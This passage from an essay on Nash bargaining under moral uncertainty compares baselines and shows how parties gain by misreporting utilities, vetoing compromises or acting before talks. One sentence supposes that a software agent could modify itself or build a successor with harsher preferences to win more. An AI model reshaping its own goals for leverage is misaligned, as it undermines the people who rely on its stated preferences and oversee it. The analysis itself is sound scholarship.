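Under the inaction baseline, Jenny's choice appears not to depend on scope. If the money would otherwise stay unspent, she lets the two die and tosses a coin for the money, whether she makes the two decisions separately or together. But this is because inaction already secures what matters most on the common-sense theory, so utilitarianism has nothing to offer in exchange for the money.

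A pair of restricted grants shows that the escape isn't general. Suppose the first grant can go to a project worth (10, 0) or one worth (0, 1), and the second to a project worth (1, 0) or one worth (0, 10). Unspent grants are worth 0 to both theories. At present, the first grant goes to the project worth (0, 1) and the second to the one worth (1, 0), so each theory controls the grant that matters less to it. With equal credences, the results are:

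| Baseline | Settled separately | Settled together |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictator | (5.5, 5.5) | (10, 10) |
| Inaction | (5.5, 5.5) | (10, 10) |
| Status quo | (1, 1) | (10, 10) |

The scope of the bargain matters most under the status-quo baseline. Each theory vetoes any change to the grant it now controls, so bargaining over one grant at a time changes nothing, even though exchanging the grants would make the outcome ten times as good by each theory's standards.

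Bundling can also do harm under the inaction baseline. In the flood case, the orchard route is worth (1, 0), the warehouse route (0, 1) and inaction (−200, 0), and the water goes through the warehouse despite 99% credence in the first theory. Suppose the same person also has a small bequest to give to a school, worth (1, 0), or to new trees, worth (0, 1), and that unspent money is worth nothing.

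If she settles the bequest separately, the school has a 99% chance of getting it. If she settles it together with the flood, the joint baseline is (−200, 0). With x as the first theory's total utility, the Nash solution maximises

(200 + x)^0.99 × (2 − x)^0.01

over values of x between 0 and 2. The maximum is at x = 0, so the money goes to the trees for certain. The 99% theory's weak bargaining position on the flood has cost it the bequest too. An agent with an inaction baseline therefore has some reason to keep emergencies apart from other decisions, but by doing so she also gives up any trades that would help both theories.

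### How much to decide at once

The scope of the bargain matters under all three baselines. In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this among the main reasons for preferring expected choiceworthiness. Nobody can plan a whole life at once, so a usable method has to give much the same advice whether one considers decisions separately or together. Expected choiceworthiness does this if all the theories agree that the decisions are morally independent, because it adds up scores, so the best overall plan combines the best choice in each decision.

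Newberry and Ord describe the same problem as a dilemma for their moral parliament. If the parliament considers one narrow decision at a time, a theory can't concede something minor now to win something important later, and the resulting series of choices may be worse by every theory's standards than another available series. Considering all decisions together prevents this, but the calculation is too complex to guide anyone. They recommend convening the parliament for decisions with significant moral stakes and reasonably clear options. This is sensible practical advice, but Jenny can't use it to determine whether she faces one such decision or two.

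Kaczmarek and colleagues argue that a person's options are the plans she is able to decide on at that moment, a view they call decisionism. On this view, Jenny should treat her situation as one choice, because she can easily decide on any of the four combinations, and she should let the two die and fund work to reduce extinction risk. A complete plan for the rest of her life isn't one of her options, because she can't decide on it now.

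They need some such rule because their approach gives an embarrassing result when decisions are treated separately. Each decision ends in a tie, and in one version of the approach every tied option is permissible. Jenny would therefore be permitted to kill one person and give the money to homeless people, which is worth (−9, −9), even though (9, 9) was available.

One might object that decisionism makes her choice depend on how well she plans and when she learns of other decisions she will face. Suppose she must decide today whether to kill, and a letter giving her control of the $1 million arrives tomorrow. If she doesn't expect the letter, she tosses a coin today and may kill someone, whereas she would certainly have let the two die if the letter had come yesterday.

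The objection is somewhat weaker if Jenny can plan for letters that might come. Let r be the chance that she gets the money, and suppose she plans to let the two die and spend any such money on extinction risk. Compared with tossing coins, utilitarianism loses 0.5 on the first matter and gains 9.5r on the second, while the common-sense theory gains 9.5 and loses 0.5r. Both theories benefit if r is above 1/19, or about 5%. Jenny doesn't need to know exactly what she will face later, but two people with the same credences may still act differently because one of them thinks further ahead.

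### Splitting a party in two

How we count the parties can matter as much as how we count the decisions. As the example with options A, B and C showed, splitting a theory raises its chance of being dictator if every theory has an equal chance, but not if each theory's chance matches our credence in it.

Abdullah's original four applications show the effect on the bargain. In both columns below, the exponents in the Nash formula are the credences, and only the lottery differs:

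| How Abdullah counts his theories | Lottery weighted by credence | Equal lottery |
|---|---|---|
| As two | (16.1, 7) | (16.1, 7) |
| Humans-only theory as two identical ones | (16.1, 7) | (15, 9) |
| All-species theory as two identical ones | (16.1, 7) | (17.4, 4.7) |

If the random-dictator lottery gives every theory an equal chance, dividing a theory into more versions raises its total chance of being chosen. Under the inaction and status-quo baselines, dividing a theory into identical copies changes nothing as long as the copies split its credence among them. Each copy has the same baseline utility as the original and vetoes the same options, so the extra vetoes don't rule out any more options.

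In practice, versions of a moral theory are seldom identical. Suppose that half of Abdullah's credence in the humans-only theory moves to a version that rates disease eradication at 10.1 instead of 9 and agrees about everything else. As dictator, this version would choose disease eradication over cash transfers, which raises the all-species theory's baseline from 15 to 16.25. The Nash solution then gives the all-species theory about 16.8, up from 16.1, and the original humans-only theory about 5.7, down from 7. The new version gets about 6.4, but would have got about 7.9 from the old solution. So a small disagreement between two similar theories about which option is best makes both worse off. From the inaction baseline, the solution is disease eradication with or without this disagreement.

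Under the inaction baseline, a version with only 1% of Abdullah's credence could use its veto to stop him from simply funding disease eradication if it considered that worse than leaving the money unspent.

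## False reports and moves made before the bargain

The Nash formula requires someone to supply the parties' utilities. When the parties are people, each knows her own preferences best and may get a better result by misreporting them. She can also improve her position without lying, by changing her own or other people's circumstances before the bargaining begins. The choice of baseline determines which of these tactics work.

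### Why a random dictator gets honest answers

Suppose a lottery over dictators is the final rule instead of a fallback. Everyone ranks the options on a ballot, somebody draws one ballot at random, and the option at the top of it wins. A false ranking can't help a voter, because her ballot matters only if it is drawn, and in that case she does best by having put her true favourite first.

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, proved that few other rules have this property. He considers rules that turn rankings without ties into a probability for each option, and calls a rule strategy-proof if no voter can ever raise her expected utility by submitting a false ranking. Every strategy-proof rule is a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either ignores all but one voter's ballot or allows only two fixed options to win. One such lottery draws two options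 at random and lets the majority choose between them.

If there are at least three options, and a rule must never pick an option that everyone likes less than another, only lotteries over dictators are left. This requirement excludes rules that allow only two options to win, because everyone might prefer a third option to both.

Gibbard finds these rules unattractive. He also proves that if a strategy-proof rule never chooses a lottery when another would be better for everyone, it must make one voter the dictator for certain. The proof uses a compromise like option C in the running example, which is worth 0.7 to each party. With equal weights, a lottery between the favourites, A and B, is worth only 0.5 to each. Both parties would rather have C, but a random dictator never picks it because nobody ranks it first. Using a random dictator to get honest reports therefore leaves each party 0.2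 worse off than C would.

Asking for utilities instead of rankings doesn't avoid the problem. Börgers and Smith (2014), in *Robust mechanism design and dominant strategy voting rules*, report a theorem that Hylland proved in 1980. Suppose a rule for choosing among three or more options always picks an option that everyone likes best and never picks one that everyone likes least. If each voter always does best by reporting utilities honestly, the rule must pick a dictator at random with fixed probabilities. The Nash solution meets those first two conditions but doesn't pick a dictator this way, so a voter can sometimes gain by lying, whatever the baseline.

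A weaker requirement is that honesty be best on average, given what each voter believes about the others. *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility* (2023) shows that even this is incompatible with full efficiency unless one voter is a dictator. The two conflict because voters gain by exaggerating how strongly they feel.

Strategy-proof rules also have trouble overriding a lone dissenter. If 99 of 100 voters have the same favourite, picking a dictator uniformly at random gives that option a 99% chance of winning. According to *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (2025), no strategy-proof and efficient rule can guarantee that such a favourite wins if voters care little about the difference between their two best options. With 100 voters, this applies when that difference is at most 1/98 of the difference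 between their second and third options.

### A false favourite

When the lottery is only a fallback, a voter's ballot affects what the others will accept, so she has a reason to lie about her favourite. To see how, add a fourth option, B′, to the running example:

| Option | Party 1 | Party 2, true value | Party 2, false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |
| B′ | −2 | 0.95 | 1 |
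| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

With honest reports and equal weights, the favourites are A and B, the random-dictator baseline is (0.5, 0.5), and the Nash solution is C.

If party 2 claims that B′ is its favourite, the baseline becomes (−0.5, 0.5). The solution is now a lottery between B and C. If t is the probability of B, it maximises

(1.2 − 0.7t) × (0.2 + 0.25t)

which gives t = 16/35, or about 0.46. Party 2's true utility rises from 0.70 to about 0.84, and party 1's falls from 0.70 to 0.38.

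Party 2's false report only swaps two options that it likes almost equally. If the lottery were the final rule, party 2 would lose 0.05 from the swap whenever it became dictator. But the lottery is a fallback, held only if the talks fail, and party 1 makes concessions to avoid B′, just as it would if party 2 sincerely wanted to hurt it. B′ is worse than B for both parties, so honest reports would have kept it out of the baseline.

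Party 1's 0.38 is less than the 0.5 that an honest lottery would have given it. The random-dictator baseline therefore guarantees a party its share of control only if the other parties are honest about their favourites. If party 2 lies more boldly and also reports B as 0.99 and C as 0.2, the solution is B for certain and party 1 gets 0.

From a fixed baseline of (0, 0), the lie in the table changes nothing, and the solution is still C.

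### Marking down the alternatives

A fixed baseline invites a different lie. Starting from (0, 0), suppose party 2 reports B as 1, C as −0.1, A as −1 and B′ as no higher than 0. It is claiming that it would rather have no agreement than accept C. Any agreement then has to include enough of a chance of B to make up for C. The Nash solution maximises

0.7(1 − t) × (1.1t − 0.1)

where t is again the chance of B. The maximum is at t = 6/11, which gives party 2 a true utility of about 0.86 and party 1 about 0.32.

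Party 2 must also lie about A. If it admitted that A is no worse than the baseline, a coin toss between A and B would look better than anything involving C. Party 2 would then get 0.5, less than it gets by being honest.

The more it exaggerates, the closer the outcome gets to its favourite. If it reports both A and C as −20, the solution gives B about a 98% chance.

The lie works even if party 2 has a weight of only 1%. From (0, 0), honest reports give it about 0.02. If it reports A and C as −1,000, it gets B with 99.9% probability. This is because even a party with little weight has a veto, and a false veto has the same effect in the formula as a real one.

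Under the random-dictator baseline, if party 2 falsely named B′ as its favourite, party 1's baseline would fall only from 0.99 to 0.97, and party 2 could get at most 0.07 from any agreement that party 1 would accept. To make party 1 accept B, party 2 would have to name an option worth −99 to party 1. The random-dictator baseline therefore limits what a small party can gain by lying much better than (0, 0) does, as long as no option is that bad for party 1.

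A fixed baseline close to the Pareto frontier also limits how much a party can get by lying. If the baseline is (0.9, 0.1), party 2 can't get more than about 0.23 by lying, because party 1 keeps at least 0.9. But such a baseline leaves little to gain from an honest agreement either.

### Any outcome the others would accept

These examples are cases of a general argument by Stuart Armstrong. *In the Pareto world liars prosper* shows that a party can sometimes gain by lying under any rule that always reaches the Pareto frontier and treats the two parties symmetrically. The proof uses two bargaining problems that lies can make look identical.

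In one problem, the options are (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.95, 0.95), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.55, 0.55), so a symmetric rule picks (0.95, 0.95). Party 2 falsely reports that (0.95, 0.95) is worth only 0.4 to it. In the other problem, the options are (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.55, 0.55), (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4), so the rule picks (0.55, 0.55). Party 1 falsely reports that (0.4, 0.6) is worth 0.6 to it and that (0.6, 0.4) is worth 0.95.

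Both lies produce the same reported options, so the rule must produce the same outcome. If that outcome includes any chance of (0, 1), party 2 gains by lying in the problem with the 0.95 compromise. If it doesn't, the outcome is between the reported points (0.95, 0.4) and (1, 0), and party 1 gets at least 0.6 instead of 0.55 by lying in the other problem.

This shows only that some lie benefits the liar. Armstrong (2013) argues in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* that lying can gain the liar as much as possible, even when nobody can influence the baseline. A liar who knows the other party's preferences can pick any option that is better than the baseline for both and report every other such option as worse than the baseline, so that the rule can select only the liar's pick. Because the Nash solution can also select lotteries, the liar may have to report very low values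 for the other options, as party 2 did with its −20.

*Lying in negotiations* extends the argument to every bargaining rule. A liar can get any outcome that the rule could produce given the honest party's utilities, by making the report that leads to it. This is also true of a random dictator, but there the liar controls the outcome only if the liar is drawn, and it does best by asking for its true favourite. Armstrong concludes that a rule that leaves more room for gains from agreement also leaves more room for lies.

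The argument assumes that the liar knows the honest party's utilities and all the options, and that the rule accepts the liar's report as true. A liar who lacks this knowledge can do worse than it would by being honest. Suppose party 2 reports A and C as −20, believing that B is worth 0 to party 1. If B is actually worth −0.1 to party 1, no option or lottery appears better than the baseline for both parties. Party 2 then gets 0 instead of the 0.7 it would have got by reporting honestly.

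Armstrong leaves open whether small lies have only small effects. In the running example, bargaining from (0, 0), party 2's report about C makes no difference as long as it is at least 0.5. A report of 0.4 raises party 2's true utility to 0.75, and a report just above 0.3 raises it to almost 0.79. Below 0.3, the solution jumps to a coin toss between A and B, and party 2 gets 0.5. Party 2 would therefore gain little from a cautious lie, and if it reported slightly too low a number, it could lose more than it had hoped to gain.

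### When everyone lies

Armstrong points out that if both parties understate the value of the alternatives, they usually end up at the baseline. Suppose each reports its own favourite as 1, C as −0.1 and the other's favourite as −2. With the baseline at (0, 0), no agreement seems to benefit both, so each gets 0 instead of 0.7. Armstrong makes an exception for cases where one outcome is better than all the others for everyone.

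Economists who study lying by both sides have found less discouraging results, but they restrict what the parties can claim. In *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, Gómez (2003) considers two people dividing goods they both want. Each knows that the other prefers more to less, so they can lie only about how strongly they feel about different amounts. If they claim too much for both claims to be met, a coin toss gives one of them everything.

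In one of his examples, one person's utility is the square root of her share and the other's equals his share. Honest reports give her a third of the goods. If people can't claim to like risk, she pretends that her utility is proportional to her share, and they divide the goods equally. If they can claim any attitude to risk, every division that gives her between a quarter and a half can be an equilibrium, where neither could gain by changing their report. All these divisions are efficient, and whoever can commit to a report first can choose among them.

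*Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs 2002) lets people also lie about which goods they prefer. The baseline is that each person keeps the goods they started with if they don't agree. In the equilibria where everyone reports a linear utility, they can end up with the same division as in a competitive market, which can be much better for both than the baseline.

So mutual lying doesn't always destroy the gains from agreement. But in these models, nobody can claim to be worse off with more goods. Moral and political disputes have no such limit, because a party can plausibly claim that almost any compromise is intolerable. The parties should then expect to end up near the baseline, so the baseline's own value matters more than which agreement the Nash solution would select from it. A baseline of (0, 0) that works well when the parties are honest becomes a poor choice, and an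 inaction baseline is a terrible choice if inaction means a flood.

The random-dictator baseline looks better by this test because an honest lottery gives each party an expected utility of 0.5, but false reports can make the lottery worse. Suppose party 1 also has a false favourite, A′, truly worth (0.95, −2), and each party reports its false favourite. The two lies cancel out in the formula, which still picks C. But if the talks fail for some other reason and the lottery is held between A′ and B′, each party's expected utility is −0.525.

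### Asking for consent instead of utilities

A procedure that calculates nothing from reported utilities can keep the lottery as a fallback without rewarding parties for misreporting their favourites. Börgers and Smith have each party submit a ranking and a list of options it would accept. If at least one option is on everyone's list, a randomly chosen party picks its favourite from those options. Otherwise, the ordinary random dictator decides. Heitzig and Simmons (2010), in *Some chance for consensus*, propose almost the same procedure, with one ballot for a consensus option and another for the fallback.

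In the running example, party 1 can accept A and C and party 2 can accept B and C, so the result is C. A party can always secure at least what it expects from the lottery by accepting only its favourite. It never gains by leaving its favourite off the list or by misreporting its ranking of the options it accepts. This doesn't contradict Gibbard's theorem, because the best list still depends on what a party expects the others to do. If each party expects the other to refuse every compromise, neither gains by accepting one, and the result is the lottery again.

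The procedure controls only what the parties write on their ballots. If party 2 convinced party 1 beforehand that it would choose B′ as dictator, party 1 would expect −0.5 from the lottery and might accept B, and party 2 wouldn't have to vote for B′. Someone can also regret a compromise after learning more about the others. Börgers and Smith show that, under a mild condition on how voters behave, no rule can sometimes do better than the lottery without sometimes leaving someone worse off, judged once all preferences are known.

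Designers of a bargaining rule can also accept some inefficiency in return for honesty. In Börgers and Postl (2009), *Efficient Compromising*, a couple have to choose an Italian, an English or a Chinese restaurant. They have opposite favourites, and the English restaurant is second on both lists. Each privately knows how much this compromise is worth to them on a scale from 0 to 1. Ideally, they would choose it whenever the two values add up to more than 1, but no rule that gives them a reason to be honest can always ensure this.

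However, Börgers and Postl calculate that the best honest rules lose surprisingly little. Under these rules, a person can get a higher chance of the compromise by giving up some of the chance of her favourite, so her choice shows what the compromise is worth to her. This result is encouraging for ordinary disagreements. But it depends on knowing everyone's ranking and how likely each possible value of the compromise is, and neither is easy to know in a bargain among billions of people.

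### Moves that need no lie

A party can also change the facts that determine the baseline. Suppose Mia and Tom share a robot with one free hour, and this time Mia's vase starts out safe on a shelf. Inaction is then worth 1 to Mia and 0 to Tom, and they split the hour.

Before they talk, Tom puts the vase on the conveyor belt. The inaction baseline falls to (0, 0), so the robot rescues the vase and Tom gets the whole hour, doubling his share without lying.

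The status-quo baseline defeats this move, because Mia still has her vase while it is on the belt. But Tom can start the robot on his own work before the talks. Mia then has her vase and the robot is working for Tom, so the baseline is (1, 1), and Tom can veto any change to the arrangement he has just created.

Neither move affects the random-dictator baseline. As dictator, Mia would keep her vase and take the hour, which is worth (2, 0). Tom would take the hour and, if Mia chooses between options he ranks equally, let the robot rescue the vase, which is worth (1, 1). The baseline is the average of the two, (1.5, 0.5), wherever the vase is and whatever the robot was doing.

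A party can still influence the lottery by changing who takes part. If everyone counts equally, a group gains by recruiting or creating people who share its views. In the running example, raising party 2's weight from 0.5 to 0.75 raises its result from 0.70 to 0.86 under the random-dictator baseline, but only to 0.75 when the baseline is (0, 0). With a status quo of (0.9, 0.1) as the baseline, its result rises only from 0.17 to 0.20.

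Harsher preferences can help under any of the baselines. Suppose party 2 sends a successor to the talks in its place, and the successor really ranks B′ first and values the other options as in the false report. The result is worth 0.84 by party 2's own standards, the same as if it had lied. If the baseline is (0, 0), a successor that would really rather have nothing than C gets party 2 0.86. People do something similar when they appoint a stubborn negotiator. A software agent could modify itself or build a successor with the required preferences. The risk is that the successor will act on those preferences if the talks fail.

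The main ways to manipulate each baseline compare as follows:

| Baseline | What a party can do | What it needs to know | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictator | Name a false favourite | Which option the others dread, and how much | Anyone, but a small party needs a far worse option |
| Random dictator | Add like-minded parties | How the rule assigns weights | Parties who can recruit or create others |
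| Inaction | Put others in danger | What they would lose if the system did nothing | Parties with power outside the system |
| Status quo | Take or start something before the talks | What will count as the present state, and when | Whoever can act first |
| Inaction or status quo | Report other options as worse than the baseline | Which agreements the others would accept | Anyone, regardless of weight |
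| All three | Adopt harsher preferences or appoint a successor with them | The same as for the corresponding lie | Parties who can change themselves or delegate |

The moves that exploit the inaction and status-quo baselines favour people who are already powerful, since they require access to the belt or the robot. Even very small parties can lie, however. When nobody can check reports, a fixed baseline may therefore be easier to exploit than a lottery, although it looks more objective.

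### When the parties are moral theories

A moral theory can't misreport its utilities or act before the bargain, for example by moving a vase or appointing a successor. The person who is uncertain assigns utilities to each theory, and if she does so honestly, there are no false reports. Gibbard's theorem then gives her no reason to use a random dictator as her final rule, since she would give up compromises like C without needing the protection against false reports.

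The person deliberating may want a particular answer. She knows every theory's utilities and all the options, which is the information Armstrong's liar needs, and nobody else is there to object. If she wants to keep eating meat, she could decide that the permissive theory considers a vegetarian dinner worse than the baseline, which would give that theory a veto over the dinner. She could also set up a standing order for her donations before she starts to deliberate, then treat those donations as what happens if she does nothing.

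An honest mistake about a theory's ranking can have the same effect as a lie. With a fixed baseline, the lies work by reporting an option as below the baseline when it is slightly above, and it is often unclear on which side a moral theory places an option. For instance, it is hard to know whether a common-sense theory ranks an unspent donation above or below one spent on a cause it treats as unimportant. The random-dictator baseline avoids that question, but it depends on which option a theory ranks first, and a small mistake can change that if the top two options are almost equal.

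She can protect herself by writing down the utilities before she calculates the result, and by asking a believer in each theory to check that theory's utilities. She can also vary the numbers she is unsure of. If a small change in one of them reverses the recommendation, the bargain gives her little guidance.

Subagents are harder to classify. The part of someone that wants to play a video game might make an evening without it feel unbearable, and so get more time to play. It is unclear whether that counts as exaggeration, because the misery is real while it lasts.

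### Checking preferences and ignoring new facts

Among people, the most direct defence is to find out what the parties really want. *Lying in negotiations* suggests inspecting an opponent's code, history and reactions, and refusing to deal with anyone whose preferences are too hard to discover. Proposals to extrapolate everyone's wishes assume something like this, since the system would work out what people want instead of asking them. Learning the parties' real preferences would expose party 2's claim about B′, but it wouldn't stop a sincerely hostile party or a successor whose preferences are real but strategically chosen.

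Armstrong also suggests hiding one's own preferences, which makes it more likely that a liar will overreach and get nothing. This defence conflicts with the previous one, because the Nash solution needs everyone's utilities. A trusted system could learn them all and keep them secret, but parties who know each other well could still guess them. Bargaining with many parties at once also helps, because a single false report is less likely to exploit all of them, although with a fixed baseline more parties also means more vetoes.

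A commenter on *Lying in negotiations* points out that sellers often set a price without asking what the buyer wants. If party 1 offers C and nothing else, party 2 has no reason to lie, because it can only accept or refuse. But whoever makes the offer has most of the power, so party 1 would probably offer something closer to A.

Fixing the baseline at a date before anyone expected the bargain would defeat both of Tom's moves. But the parties could still lie about how much the state at that date was worth to them, and they may disagree about what that state was.

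The remaining defence is to ignore changes that a party made to gain an advantage. The baseline would then reflect a flood but not sabotage. However, this requires judging motives, and Tom could say that he moved the vase to dust the shelf. Ignoring every change a party caused would avoid that problem, but a woman who had spent ten years improving her land would then lose the credit for her work.

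The same difficulty arises with preferences. If party 2 built a successor to bargain for it, the system could treat the successor as if it had party 2's original preferences. That seems right for software designed for the occasion, but wrong for a daughter whose parents raised her in a strict religion, even if they hoped her vote would help their cause, because her convictions are now her own. A rule based only on where preferences came from would treat both cases alike.
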